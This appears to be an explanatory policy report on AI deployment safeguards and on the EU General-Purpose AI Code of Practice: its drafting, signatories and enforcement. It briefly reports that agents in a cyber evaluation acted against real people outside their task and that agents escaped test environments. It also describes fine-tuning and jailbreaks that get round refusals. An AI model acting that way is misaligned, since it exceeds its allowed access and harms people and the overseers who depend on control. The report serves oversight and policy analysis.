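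Some experts also expected filters to stop average users but not determined attackers, and tests in 2025 and 2026 largely support this. Others worried about free speech, legitimate uses and keeping filters up to date. Anthropic's low refusal rates partly address the concern about legitimate uses for filters on weapons questions, but they don't measure the effects of filters on political speech, where people disagree about what a provider should block.

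### Restrictions on fine-tuning

A little fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, so a provider may offer fine-tuning only to customers it has checked, or not at all for its most capable model. Running separate classifiers on the fine-tuned model's inputs and outputs also helps, since the customer's training doesn't change the classifiers. A probe may become less accurate, because it reads the model's activations, which fine-tuning can alter.

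Screening customers' training data can miss examples that make a model harmful. A scan for violent or hateful text would probably have missed the insecure code that made GPT-4o hostile in Betley and colleagues' experiment. The AI Security Institute says that access to fine-tuning can create weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

Multiple experts in the 2024 survey agreed that restricting fine-tuning could reduce risk, and several thought it would keep safeguards intact. Some were unsure whether companies could recognise dangerous training data. Others pointed out that attackers may not need fine-tuning if they can already get round a model's safeguards. There was also concern that the restrictions would block useful improvements, and one expert suggested that they would suit specialised biological design tools better than general-purpose models.

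### Restrictions on tools and autonomy

Once a model can browse the web, run code or send payments, its mistakes can cause harm directly. Providers can limit this harm with permissions. For example, an assistant might be able to read a user's email and draft replies but need the user's approval to send them. If separate software enforces the rule, as in Debenedetti and colleagues' system, the rule holds even when a hidden instruction has fooled the model.

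In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had, in a small number of runs, used their internet access to act against real people outside their task. It had given them that access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. Restricting access is a harder choice for commercial providers, because customers pay for the same access that makes an agent dangerous.

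Uuk and colleagues gave web browsing, long tasks and setting new sub-goals as examples of what a provider might restrict. Multiple experts expected such limits to reduce the risks from CBRN weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but some expected less effect on bias and harm to democratic processes, which need not involve advanced abilities. Several doubted that companies would give up profitable features. Others thought that skilled programmers could rebuild the missing functions or that development would move underground. One expert preferred to define restrictions by risk scenario rather than by function, which would let an agent browse a shop's website but not access a power station's control system.

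### Access in stages

Under staged access, a provider starts with few users and applications and allows more as it gains confidence from monitoring. Uuk and colleagues' definition would require a provider that plans to publish a model's parameters to first offer the model in stages through an interface. This gives the provider a chance to find problems while it can still withdraw the model.

A small trial finds common problems but may miss rare ones. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of showing it. A million conversations would almost certainly include several cases, but by then the model is in wide use.

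Several experts noted that staged release is already normal in software and other industries. Their objections were mostly that a trial can miss risks that appear only with many different users, and that a patient attacker can wait for the full release. One expert also worried that unequal access would give those admitted first an advantage over everyone else.

### Customer checks

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where firms have to establish who their clients are. An AI provider could require them for its most dangerous models or for customers who generate very large amounts of text. A vetted virologist could then get answers that a filter blocks for the public, and a suspended user would find it harder to return under another name.

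The surveyed experts were divided on know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Several thought the checks would deter deliberate misuse by less sophisticated people, especially for weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Many were sceptical because state actors and skilled criminals can get round identity checks, as some do in finance. They also mentioned privacy and the exclusion of legitimate users. KYC checks would not prevent unintended harm, such as bias. Some experts suggested levels of access, or combining KYC with live monitoring, which could catch a customer who passed the check and misused the model later.

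### Downloaded and stolen models

None of these controls is part of a model's parameters, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. The AI Security Institute adds that the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add filters, but they protect only its own service.

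If someone steals a closed model's parameters, the provider can't see their prompts or stop them by suspending accounts, just as it can't when someone downloads an open model. Guardrails therefore depend on information security, which the survey listed as a separate measure. Several experts pointed out that the value of information security depends on how much more dangerous a company's private models are than those already available to the public. One noted that there was no precedent for the theft of such a model.

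Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, at least in cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. The institute still sees value in guarding the most capable models, because the delay gives others time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. A software company could use a closed model during those months to find and repair flaws in its software before attackers had an equally capable model without safeguards.

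## What the EU Code of Practice and developers adopted

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to give providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, using the replies to the 2024 consultation and comments on three drafts. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk, lists several measures from the AI Office's questionnaire as examples. A provider can choose other measures if it can show that they make the risk acceptable.

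### From eleven measures to eight examples

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, November 2024) named only three broad classes of safety mitigation: changes to a model's behaviour, safeguards around the model, and safety tools for other people to use. The drafters had begun work only in October and wrote that they had not had time for detailed proposals.

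Some respondents asked which mitigations the Code would require. In the second draft, published in December, the drafters encouraged providers to consider six kinds. They explained that the field had few solutions known to work, and that a fixed set of measures could become outdated or even counterproductive. They preferred to judge providers by outcomes.

The second draft also contained many numerical targets. For example, it would have required providers to compare the risk with and without mitigations for 100 percent of the systemic risks they identified. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) dropped such targets and tightened the reporting duties instead. The final Code keeps the comparison of risks as one of these duties.

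The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives eight examples of safety mitigations. The table shows how the first two drafts and the final Code treated the consultation's eleven measures. "On the list" refers to the list of safety mitigations.

| Measure in the 2024 consultation | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
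|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection, cleaning, quality control | Not on the list | On the list | On the list |
| Model design for trustworthiness | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Fine-tuning for trustworthiness and alignment | Part of "behavioural modifications" | On the list | On the list, without naming RLHF or Constitutional AI |
| Unlearning | Not named | Not named | Not named |
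| Deployment guardrails | Part of "safeguards placed around the model" | Split into filters and restricted access | Split into filters and staged access |
| Architecture, components, tools or autonomy | Not on the list | Not on the list | Partly, under safe ecosystems of AI agents |
| Detection and labelling of AI content | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Regular model updates | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |
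| Ongoing measurement of performance | Under risk assessment | Under risk assessment | Under risk assessment |
| Identification and mitigation of misuse | Under monitoring after release | Under filters and monitoring | Under filters and monitoring |
| Access control to tools and autonomy | Not on the list | Not on the list | Partly, under safe ecosystems of AI agents |

The list therefore does not name unlearning. A provider could still use it, either as a change to the model's behaviour or under the last item, "other emerging safety mitigations". The omission fits the state of unlearning methods at the time. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, a position paper from February 2025, examined the ways unlearning might help providers comply with the AI Act and identified technical gaps in each.

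Model design had 90 percent support in the consultation, but the Code has no separate entry for it. The nearest item covers techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour, which is much narrower and more demanding than an appropriate level of reliability, fairness or security.

The list includes data filtering. Samwald and colleagues give the example of filtering out data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as writing out reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer. This example is surprising because the experiments of 2025 and 2026 found filtering more successful at removing specialised knowledge than at preventing bad tendencies. Providers may filter for either purpose, since the example does not limit them.

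Labelling is no longer on this list because other rules cover it. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code of practice on how to label and mark this content.

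The final list also has items that the consultation did not include. These include offering safety tools to others, trying to make a model's written reasoning more transparent, and defending against a model that undermines its own safeguards. Another item covers AI agents, with incident monitoring and ways to identify a model as examples. These additions shift the list's focus away from chatbots and towards models that act with less supervision.

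### How a provider shows that a risk is acceptable

The process starts before a model goes on sale, when the provider writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and which mitigations it expects to need as its models become more capable. The provider must give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

For each model, the provider identifies systemic risks and works out scenarios in which they could cause harm. It tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and compares the result with its own criteria. If the risk is too high, it adds mitigations and repeats the assessment. It may release the model only once it has judged the risks acceptable, individually and together.

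The criteria normally consist of tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities. The provider also needs a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something or users may find a way around a safeguard.

Suppose a model reaches a tier at which it could guide a novice through most of the work of growing a dangerous virus. Its provider will accept this risk only if skilled testers get useful answers to no more than 1 percent of their dangerous requests. Without safeguards, they get useful answers to 60 percent. Training the model to refuse lowers this to 14 percent, and a filter blocks 95 percent of the remaining useful answers, so testers get useful answers to only 0.7 percent of their dangerous requests.

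The model fails once the provider applies its safety margin, which doubles the measured rate from 0.7 to 1.4 percent to allow for attacks the testers did not find. If the provider improves the filter to stop 98 percent of the remaining answers, the measured rate falls to 0.28 percent, or 0.56 percent with the margin, and the model passes.

The same safeguards would not be enough if the provider published the model's parameters. Anyone could remove the filter and train away the refusals, so the rate could return to 60 percent. The Code of Practice requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. Providers must take their release strategy into account when judging robustness.

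Before release, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report with a detailed justification of its decision. The report has to cover:

- every safety mitigation, how it meets the Code's requirements, and its limitations
- the risk with the mitigations in place, compared with what the model can do when testers draw out its full abilities
- the conditions under which the provider's justification would no longer hold
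- the results of the relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each

The last requirement lets the AI Office check some of the provider's conclusions. A provider might report that a model gave no useful help with a virus, for instance, when the examples show that it described the right method and made one small mistake. An official who saw only the overall score would miss this.

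### What the Code implies for a ranking

The Code does not rank mitigations, and their order on the list has no legal significance. A provider could leave out data filtering and rely on refusals, filters and staged access. Another could publish its model's parameters and rely much more heavily on filtering the training data, if it could show that this was enough.

The robustness requirement still favours different measures depending on how a model is released. A provider of an open-weight model would find data filtering easier to justify than the unlearning methods of 2024, which a little fine-tuning can undo. A provider that offers its model only through an interface can give more weight to filters and monitoring.

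Samwald and colleagues also expect providers to use at least the state of the art in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Providers may use alternatives to the usual techniques if they can show equal or better results. The Code encourages methods that reduce a danger without removing useful abilities, such as lowering biological risk while leaving medical research largely unaffected. This could favor the newer kinds of unlearning if they work in large models.

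This approach avoids a problem with the survey ratings, because a provider has to assess its measures together, for a particular model and a particular risk. For example, the provider can judge a filter's usefulness against nerve agents separately from its usefulness against biased job references. However, two providers may choose different criteria and tests, so their reports may be no easier to compare than the survey ratings.

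In the first draft of the Code, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues asked respondents what the severity tiers should be and whether a standard was emerging. The final Code lets the provider choose the tiers and decide what counts as acceptable, but requires it to describe and justify its criteria. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, so the Commission can still find the result inadequate.

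### Objections and the drafters' answers

Industry groups had asked for this flexibility. Before drafting began, CIPL urged the AI Office to avoid a prescriptive Code and let the measures depend on a model's context and risk. The examples listed in the final Code are optional, which gives providers much of what CIPL wanted, but the reporting duties are extensive.

Companies were less successful in limiting access for outside evaluators. During the drafting, industry critics argued that giving evaluators enough time, computing power and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond normal practice. They wanted the Code to accept alternatives such as bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). Samwald and colleagues included bug bounties among the possible ways to monitor a released model. But they kept the requirement that providers give an adequate number of independent evaluators free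 access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards, which helps evaluators see how much the safeguards add. A provider is exempt if its model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an approved reference model.

In the first draft of the Code, the drafters proposed that the report sent to the AI Office be identical to the one a company used for its own release decision. Respondents objected that this was burdensome and might lead legal departments to demand approval before staff could research systemic risks. The drafters removed the requirement and instead asked providers to explain their reasoning. The change may protect candid research inside companies, but the AI Office may also see a more polished account than the managers who approved the release saw.

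The civil society group ALLAI wrote in its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) that the first draft had critical omissions, and pointed out that the consultation had been about *trustworthy* general-purpose AI. By the third draft, the drafters had changed the first draft's principle about supporting the "AI safety ecosystem" to one about "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI". The final list of safety mitigations still has no entry for reliability or fairness.

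According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final duty requires providers to bring systemic risks to an acceptable level before they proceed any further with a model. How strict this duty is depends on where a provider sets that level and whether the AI Office accepts it.

The people who led the work on the Code's safety chapter wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon also cover models that are not among the most advanced. Detailed reports may be reasonable for a few large companies but a heavy burden for a smaller one whose model is well behind the leaders. The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to give less detail.

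Some outside commentators welcomed the Code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) called it a powerful incentive for safer practices, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it might influence what people expect of leading developers elsewhere. Both assessments appeared in July 2025, before any provider had applied the final text.

### Who has signed

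Euronews reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code (Kroet, 2025). Meta had announced that it would not. By August 2026, the European Commission's official list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

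Many of the signatories are small companies, and the safety chapter is relevant only to those with the most advanced models. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gives a better idea of the Code's coverage. It compares eight leading developers with the Code's requirements and lists published safety frameworks for five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All of these except Meta have signed, Google DeepMind through its parent company, Google. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for which the paper lists no framework, are also absent from the Commission's list of signatories.

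Companies that have not signed the Code must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance in another way. The Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and said this would bring more predictability and less paperwork (European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025)).

Signing the safety chapter is also weak evidence that a company's safeguards are strong. xAI and Google had both signed it, yet their models had the weakest safeguards of the four that FAR.AI tested in July 2026. The companies may have judged that these models weren't capable enough to need stronger protection, but the results show how much safeguards can differ among companies that made the same commitments.

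### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps, impose fines and restrict a model's access to the EU market. Models already on sale when providers' duties began in August 2025 have a longer transition period, so two models from the same company can be subject to different rules.

The AI Office added 38 people to monitor companies, according to the Associated Press story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, published by KIRO 7. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the Commission opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may be the first to notice when a safeguard stops working.

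The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In the second, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and also asked how they complied with copyright law.

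The safety requests followed incidents in which AI agents escaped from their test environments. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself, which would make it less dependent on tests designed by the companies whose safeguards it has to judge.

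Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October. Arab 48 says that more than 30 companies were asked about safety and security, whereas Mondaq says that they were asked about training data and copyright. Mondaq's account is probably more reliable here because it is more detailed and separates the two sets of requests. The requests do not mean that the Commission has found a violation. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

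A further ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). On the same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about apps that create such images. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so they do not test how well a model's own safeguards work.

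### What developers report using

In their 2025 and 2026 publications, the leading developers focus mostly on fine-tuning and deployment guardrails. Anthropic trains its models on its constitution and also uses classifiers, while OpenAI trains its models on its written safety rules and adds separate safeguards to its products.

One reason for this preference is that developers can adjust refusals and filters without repeating the main training run. Another is that companies can report measurements of filters, such as the share of attacks they stop and the share of harmless requests they block.

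Data filtering is harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic's published experiment does not show how the company trained the models it sells. Evidence about model design is mostly indirect and comes from tests of whether a model invents facts or follows hidden instructions.

Unlearning has the least evidence of use. Anthropic does not use removable modules in its production models, though other developers may use some form of unlearning without announcing it.

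In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model was not among the consultation's eleven measures, but the Code includes it among the steps a provider can take when a risk is unacceptable.

Widespread use of filters and refusal training does not show that they reduce risk more than the alternatives. Developers may prefer them because they are cheaper, easier to adjust or less damaging to a model's abilities. The Model Reports could reveal more about developers' reasons, because providers must describe all their safety mitigations and the limitations of each. But providers write these reports for the AI Office, and outside researchers depend largely on what companies choose to publish.
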